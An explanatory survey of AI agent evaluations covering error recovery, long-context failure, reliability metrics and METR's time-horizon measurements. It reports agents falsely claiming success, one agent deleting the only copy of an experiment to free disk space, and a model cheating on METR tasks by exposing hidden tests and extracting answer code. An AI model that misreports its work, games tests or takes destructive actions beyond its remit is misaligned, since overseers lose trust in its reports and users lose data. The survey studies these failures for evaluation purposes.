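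Without hints, GPT 5.5 rescued 21.7% of its failed runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. Among openly available models, Kimi-K3 rescued 12.0% and the others at most 4.6%. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took over 25 steps after the mistake, with the evidence out of view, no model rescued any runs. In two-thirds of the attempts where the mistake was in a different application, the agent never went back to it.

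These rates cover only the failed runs, which are the hardest cases for a strong model. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks when it started from scratch, so it had only 27 failed runs to rescue. The same selection may explain an older comparison of three models, reported by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest model only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain are harder to correct. If so, better models will fail less often without becoming much better at rescuing the runs that do fail.

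### Losing track in a long history

Hu and colleagues' agents could no longer see their mistakes because the harness removed old screenshots. Agents can also lose track of information that is still in the context window. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents the same 15 kinds of task while increasing the amount of material in the environment, such as the number of courses whose exam dates the agent had to collect. A program checked the final result.

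| Material in the environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| 32,000 tokens | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

One agent read the first 100 of more than 200 products in a shop, found no match, and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. An agent with more records has more work to do as well as more text to track, so memory does not explain the whole decline. At the largest size, the material also exceeded Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window.

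Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, measured how adding irrelevant history affects agents' performance on the same tasks. They split web tasks into two parts, the second depending on the first, and inserted records of unrelated tasks in between. With no insertions, o4-mini succeeded 46.2% of the time and GPT-4.1 44.4%. With a history of 150,000 tokens, the rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%.

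In a survey of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh and colleagues attribute this decline to lost objectives and repetitive loops rather than to failed retrieval. But the original counts suggest that retrieval mattered a great deal. Across all history lengths, GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right website in 72% of attempts, and Claude 3.7 in 48%. The agent usually carried on with the latest unrelated task. It might keep looking for restaurants on Yelp, for example, when the user wanted a park map from Six Flags.

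Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1 also got stuck in loops in more than 40% of attempts, typically repeating the same useless action until they ran out of steps. Explicit instructions to recognise a loop and try something else often didn't help. Claude 3.7 looped in only 17% of attempts, but it stopped before finishing in another 16%, compared with 3% for o4-mini.

Agents do not always do worse when they have more material to work with. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on software projects of 10,000 to a million tokens. Their scores for understanding the code stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 out of 1 at every size. The agents started with little more than a file list and searched for what they needed, so a big project did not have to fill the context window. However, the score measures qualities such as consistent naming and valid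 references between files, and does not establish that the finished program works. Every model scored only between 0.32 and 0.37 on one of the score's five components, which measures how consistently agents referred back to earlier turns.

Qiu and colleagues also found that, after about 12 turns, agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls. Albayaydh and colleagues describe this as an accelerating loss of performance, but the drop was in the agents' efficiency score, and their understanding of the code did not decline.

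Agents can also break down when their context window is not full. Vending-Bench tests agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely escaped. These collapses had no clear link to the context window filling up. A steady accumulation of small errors would not produce this split between good runs and disastrous ones.

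Agents can also depart from their goal while every step looks reasonable. Researchers call this goal drift. Chen and colleagues describe one cause, compaction, which shortens the conversation. The shortened version may omit a safety rule from the start of the task because nothing has tested the rule yet, and the agent then continues without it.

The long-history tests used models from 2025, several generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their exact failure rates are probably out of date. The more recent recovery results show that silent mistakes and lost evidence were still serious problems for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

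### Claiming success too early

Stopping too early is itself a frequent cause of failure. Hu and colleagues traced 23.5% of their failed runs to a wrong decision about when to stop. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where a program checks the resulting database. Among agents designed to announce when they had finished, 75.8% of failures included a false claim of success. These false claims were more common on easy tasks, where agents claimed success after very little exploration.

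Newer models still have this fault, though at a lower rate in at least one setting. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested three agents that controlled a robot by writing code, giving each 75 attempts. They wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. The agent powered by OpenAI's Astra more often ended with a correct assessment. These rates are not directly comparable with AppWorld's, because the tasks differ and some robot attempts ran out of budget before the agent could report anything.

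Asking a model to check for mistakes is a weak safeguard. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running totals at every turn, the Gemma models improved at first but used up their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. A separate model reviewing the record of a run does not necessarily do better. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the first mistake in a run. The best found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of command-line runs.

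A false claim of success can also hide damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built correctly, and the benchmark recorded the task as solved.

### Faults of the model and faults of the harness

Chen and colleagues found no controlled comparison that settles how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness, which they consider the most consequential open measurement problem in the field. Smaller experiments that change one and hold the other fixed still help to separate the model's faults from the harness's.

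Overloaded context is largely a harness problem. In LOCA-bench's 128,000-token setting, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% with the basic harness and 49.3% when it could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result. More software doesn't always help. The same model scored 26.7% in Anthropic's more elaborate Claude Agent framework, where it started subagents without giving them the tools they needed. Even 49.3% is only about half of the 96.0% the model scored with little material, so much of the difficulty remained. Lost reasoning is also a harness problem, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

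Diagnosis and repair depend more on the model. Even when Hu and colleagues told the agents where the mistake was, the leading models failed to repair more than half of their runs. Training on examples of recovery raised a small Qwen model's recovery rate from almost zero to about 10%, whereas more training on error-free runs raised its ordinary success rate but did not change its recovery rate. Neither kind of training solved cases where the agent could no longer see the evidence. In those cases, the harness has to keep a record and the model has to consult it.

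False claims of success fall between the two. A harness can keep a job running until the tests pass, as in the billing example, but many jobs have no tests. A trained checker can help with some of these. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, and used it to choose the best of several attempts by the same agent. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on the command-line tasks, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biological data analysis, a field that Scout's training did not cover.

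## Do agents succeed consistently?

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, so users can't tell whether an agent always fails certain tasks or fails each task occasionally. When researchers repeat each task several times, they find that agents do some of both. Agents' accuracy has also improved faster than their reliability, though that finding depends partly on how researchers define reliability.

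### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of their attempts. Agent A always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task. Two measures tell them apart: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

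pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

| | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Once people know which tasks Agent A can do, they can leave those to it and do the others themselves. Choosing tasks this way doesn't help with Agent B. Any of its results might be wrong, so someone has to check every one.

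If results are easy to check, however, Agent B is more useful. A harness can rerun it until the tests pass, and five attempts will almost always be enough, whereas Agent A will fail the same tasks no matter how often it tries. So pass@k is the better guide when a program can check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. Pass^k matters more when the first attempt takes effect immediately, as when an agent pays a refund.

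Real agents fall between A and B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in that last third half the time, its average would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of 3%.

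METR normally runs each task six times, so some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved may be ones it would fail once in ten attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would succeed on all six 53% of the time.

### Customer-service agents

The measure pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to it, follows a written company policy and uses tools to look up or change records. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. In 2024, agents running on GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

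Models have since nearly mastered one of the test's successors, in which the agent guides a customer through fixing a phone problem. Artificial Analysis reports a best score of 99.1% on those tasks. It reports a best score of 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max, on a newer and harder banking version, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of company documents. In an earlier post that discussed Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra, which develops these tests, put the room for improvement on the banking tasks at about 63 percentage points, which implies a best score of about 37%.

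Faults in the tests can distort measures of consistency. Other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, and *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the test to Japanese, reports that some τ-bench tasks are still unsolvable after revisions. An agent fails an unsolvable task every time, so the failures look like a stable weakness in the agent.

On CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 averaged 68% on single attempts and 53% when it had to succeed three times out of three. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate on single attempts, at 67%, but more consistent, at 58%. Both were far more consistent than Agent B would be, since a 68% chance of success on every task would give a pass^3 of only 31%.

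### Is reliability rising as fast as accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), is the most detailed study of agent reliability. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
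| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions | Injected faults into tool calls with 20% probability, changed the formats, and wrote five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Asked the agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 |
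| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | Had a language model review the record of each run |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. The team reports safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, a set of research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

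The newest models in the study continued this pattern. On τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a reliability score of 0.81 out of 1. For GPT-5.5, Princeton reports 79.5% and 0.89. The team also tested GPT-5.2 at a medium reasoning setting, so this may explain part of the difference. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

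Some dimensions improved much more than others. Most agents now handle broken tools and changed formats well, but a casual rewording of a request can still lower their success rate, especially on GAIA. Recent models also break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Their average confidence has moved closer to their average success rate. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing their successes from their failures, so users can't rely on it to decide which results to check.

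The slow progress on consistency is harder to interpret. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the team calculates:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs score 1 for outcome consistency, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the team wanted a measure independent of accuracy. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, this small model from 2024 solved only 20.5% of the τ-bench tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, almost as high as GPT-5.2's 0.80. In Princeton's GAIA results, one agent with 25.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.82, and another with 79.2% accuracy has 0.84.

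An agent can therefore improve while its consistency score falls. If it always failed a task and now solves it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, while its pass^5 rises from 0% to 3%. Some of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from agents that now occasionally solve tasks they always failed before. These improvements can't explain agents' trouble with rephrased requests or their uninformative confidence ratings, which the team measured in other ways.

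METR's results are more encouraging. The length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has grown at much the same rate as the length they complete half the time, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. It has not measured the length they complete 99% of the time, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR and the Princeton team could both be right, because as agents improve, they can become dependable on tasks that used to be difficult while remaining erratic on the hardest tasks they can sometimes solve.

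In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt progress will be that steady, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if agents were accurate enough, and they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised work with high stakes. An agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day would make ten mistakes at 99% accuracy and one at 99.9%.

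An agent can be much less accurate and still be useful when a person reviews its work. The team argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They cite human review to explain why programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their mistakes.

### Humanity's First Exam

Models are not fully consistent even on easy questions with no tools and only one turn. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

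The Google team started with elementary mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, and sorted the skills involved into 23 types. They then wrote new questions for each type. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers judged it simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to miss. For each question, they wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout but required the same skill. Each variant also had to cause at least one failure among seven models.

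Four people then tried each original question without tools. The team kept the questions that at least three people answered correctly and removed any with ambiguous wording or doubtful answers. That left 136 families, each with one original question and three variants.

Every model attempted every question six times. Pass^4 is the share of all possible groups of four attempts in which every answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, 5 of the 15 possible groups contain no error, so its pass^4 is 33% even though its average is 83%. The strictest measure multiplies the pass^4 scores of a family's four questions to give the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

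| Model | One attempt | Four out of four on one question | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

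The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. All five solved at least one question in every family, and Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack the ability.

GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always failed the same few questions, as Agent A would. Its chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four attempts was 97.9%, almost the same as its single-attempt score, so trying again hardly helped. But a model that failed one question usually answered the other three in the family correctly, so the failures are more likely to come from a particular image or wording than from a missing general skill. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model failed every time, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

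Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so visual errors were more common than that share alone would predict. A language model classified the errors, and a second model's classification put the visual share at 72%. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses a separate set of 2,876 questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

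More reasoning helped little with visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strictest measure rose only from 66.8% to 69.9% for these questions, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following ones. This could be a problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, since a misread screen can spoil every later step.

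The exam included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't measure how consistently models answer everyday questions. Scores would probably be higher on an ordinary sample of easy questions. The selection biased results less against the newest models, because 16 of the 18 came out after the team had finished collecting questions. Their failures show that some weaknesses of earlier models persist, but not how often users would encounter them.

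People also made mistakes on the exam. On the original questions kept in the final set, 90.8% of their answers were correct, but they were not asked to answer 16 related questions in a row.

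## How long a task can agents complete?

By late 2026, leading agents could complete software tasks that would take a human expert about a working week. The figure comes from METR, which measures an agent's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the agent to complete at a given success rate. Horizons have been doubling every few months, and that trend has held up well under reanalysis. The estimates for individual agents are much less certain, and they apply to well-specified tasks that a program can score.

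### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them as they complete self-contained tasks as fast as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, times of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) but an ordinary average of two and a half.

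Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model on a small practice set, runs the agent several times on every task in the main set, and records each run as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

The fit finds the values of h and b that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so nine similar tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

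The 80% horizon follows from setting p(t) to 0.8:

1 + (t ÷ h)^b = 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

(t ÷ h)^b = 0.25

t = h × 4^(−1/b)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. These figures fit b ≈ 0.6, since 12 × 4^(−1/0.6) is roughly 1.2 hours. The half-life formula, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, would give an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours.

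| Human time for the task | METR's curve (h = 12 hours, b = 0.6) | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 79% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 6% |

Much of the difference comes from a few failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 50% horizon fell despite the better record because, without the early failures, the fitted curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply. With a 50% horizon of nine hours, a constant risk of failure would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, much closer to the fitted one.

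A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent can run unattended. METR finds that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. An agent can run for days without attempting anything long in this sense. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

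### From minutes to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted those data much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

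The new suite changed the estimates for older and newer models in opposite directions. The table gives the 50% horizon in minutes, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
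| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Because the early estimates fell and the recent ones rose, the trend became steeper. Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth:

growth per year = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
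| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth looks faster in more recent periods on both suites, which suggests progress has sped up. But the choice of tasks affects the estimate almost as much as the choice of period. For models since 2023, switching to the new suite raised estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

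Models soon outgrew the larger suite too. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that its estimated horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

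On November 20, METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. If the working week refers to METR's usual 50% measure, an agent would still fail about half of the tasks of that length.

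### How firm are the numbers?

METR's staff have warned against taking single estimates literally. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein wrote about Opus 4.6, as Understanding AI reported. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could tell that its horizon was long but couldn't put a firm upper limit on it.

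A few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Nearly all the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, though such training would be an obvious explanation for the drop. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other optimisation tasks of this kind, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

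A company can improve its results on METR's chart without training on METR's exact tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, largely cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering. AI companies train heavily for both because customers want them. On this view, the chart measures progress on the skills that companies are working hardest to improve, so it is a poor guide to other skills. The larger suite reduces the influence of any one task, but it covers the same three fields.

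How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times for the November suite are estimates too. When METR checked its estimates against measured times, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Even a single timed attempt was within a factor of three only 80% of the time.

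Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%.

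METR's treatment of failed human attempts has the opposite effect. It averages only the successful times, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

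The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. It can be steadier than the horizons because if every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel this way. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short and the chart would understate growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

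Even an accurately measured human completion time depends on who does the task. METR's participants are skilled but new to the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and acknowledges that a professional who already knows the code would usually finish sooner. A task rated at eight hours on METR's scale might take an experienced team member much less time. Converting a horizon directly into saved staff time could therefore overstate the savings, though this has little effect on comparisons between models.

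**The shape of the curve.** METR has also tested how much its results depend on the formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks gave every model the same slope, b, because estimating separate slopes adds noise. In March 2026, METR corrected an unintended penalty in its fitting procedure that had made every curve too shallow. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR says that results under most reasonable modelling choices stay within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty.

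**Cheating.** Those intervals do not account for uncertainty about how to handle cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with its basic harness.

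To catch cheating, METR normally uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several human reviewers then check and rescore. But reviewers cannot tell whether an agent that cheated would have solved the task honestly. Counting such runs as failures may understate what the agent can do, while counting them as successes gives it credit for something no user wants.

### Is every doubling the same size?

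Some critics object to the scale itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A small rise in score might reflect a huge improvement in ability, or a large rise might reflect a tiny one. METR's scale may have the same problem. An hour is a fixed unit of human time, but an extra hour of human work may not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI.

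Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 26 models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that educational testers use to estimate both students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. If most models solve one 20-minute task but only the strongest solve another, the second is harder for AI, even though people take equally long over both. Nguyen and Fithian estimated every task's difficulty this way, then fitted a flexible curve showing how difficulty changes with human time.

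In METR's formula, each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true for most task lengths but not between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that look identical on METR's chart.

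Their curve also predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement was among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the finding changes the early part of METR's chart much more than the recent part.

It also doesn't change the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model from all its results, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability even where its time estimates are wrong.

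Their data also show that the time a task takes humans only partly predicts whether a model will succeed. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, and each run were independent, about 60% of its sets of repeated runs on a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Something other than length makes certain tasks reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model, which fits the finding that GPT-5 always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others.

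The longer tasks in the November update raise the same problem. The reanalysis covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight-line relationship continues beyond that. If difficulty levels off again for tasks that take several days, horizons could rise sharply with only a modest gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall even as models improve. Because most of the human times are estimates, it would be hard to tell a real change in progress from a change in how difficulty rises with task length.

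Human time is an even weaker measure of difficulty for some other kinds of task. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. However capable an agent is, its horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the agent. On video-understanding tasks, human time was only weakly related to whether an AI succeeded, and METR questioned whether the measure was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar result for a broad range of ordinary work tasks.

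### Tasks that need judgment

METR built its chart from automatically scored tasks, and it has long known that such tasks overstate what agents can do. In its original paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work in any job, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

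The November update addressed part of this gap with tasks that require judgment and are relevant to AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR might use in its own work. METR's researchers scored the designs because no program could judge whether an evaluation measures something that matters, is hard for models to cheat on, and has a reasonable cost.

Press accounts of the result appear to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 earned the grade "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal gives the same grades, but the article's summary says that no model cleared the bar. These reports could all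 be true if the bar marks a competent design and METR wanted something better before using one. Neither account explains what the bar was, so the improvement over the year is clearer than the level the models have reached.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Unlike designing an evaluation, this task only requires the model to recognise how good an existing argument is. The result is a problem for any plan to use models to judge open-ended work, especially in training, where a model can learn to exploit a flawed scorer.

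The same week, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks set by its own employees than on the verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used company data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in daily work. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who studied agent reliability, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

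It is much harder to say how fast models are improving at judgment. METR has only a few tasks that test it, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a change of grade, which can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

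## How well do agents perform on real work?

On real work, agents often fail tasks much shorter than the week-long ones they can complete in tests. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI worked on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and completed just under half of them without anyone stepping in. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on work its staff do, none met the standard it sets for employees. The gap between tests and real work is large, though some published estimates of it are probably too high.

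### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

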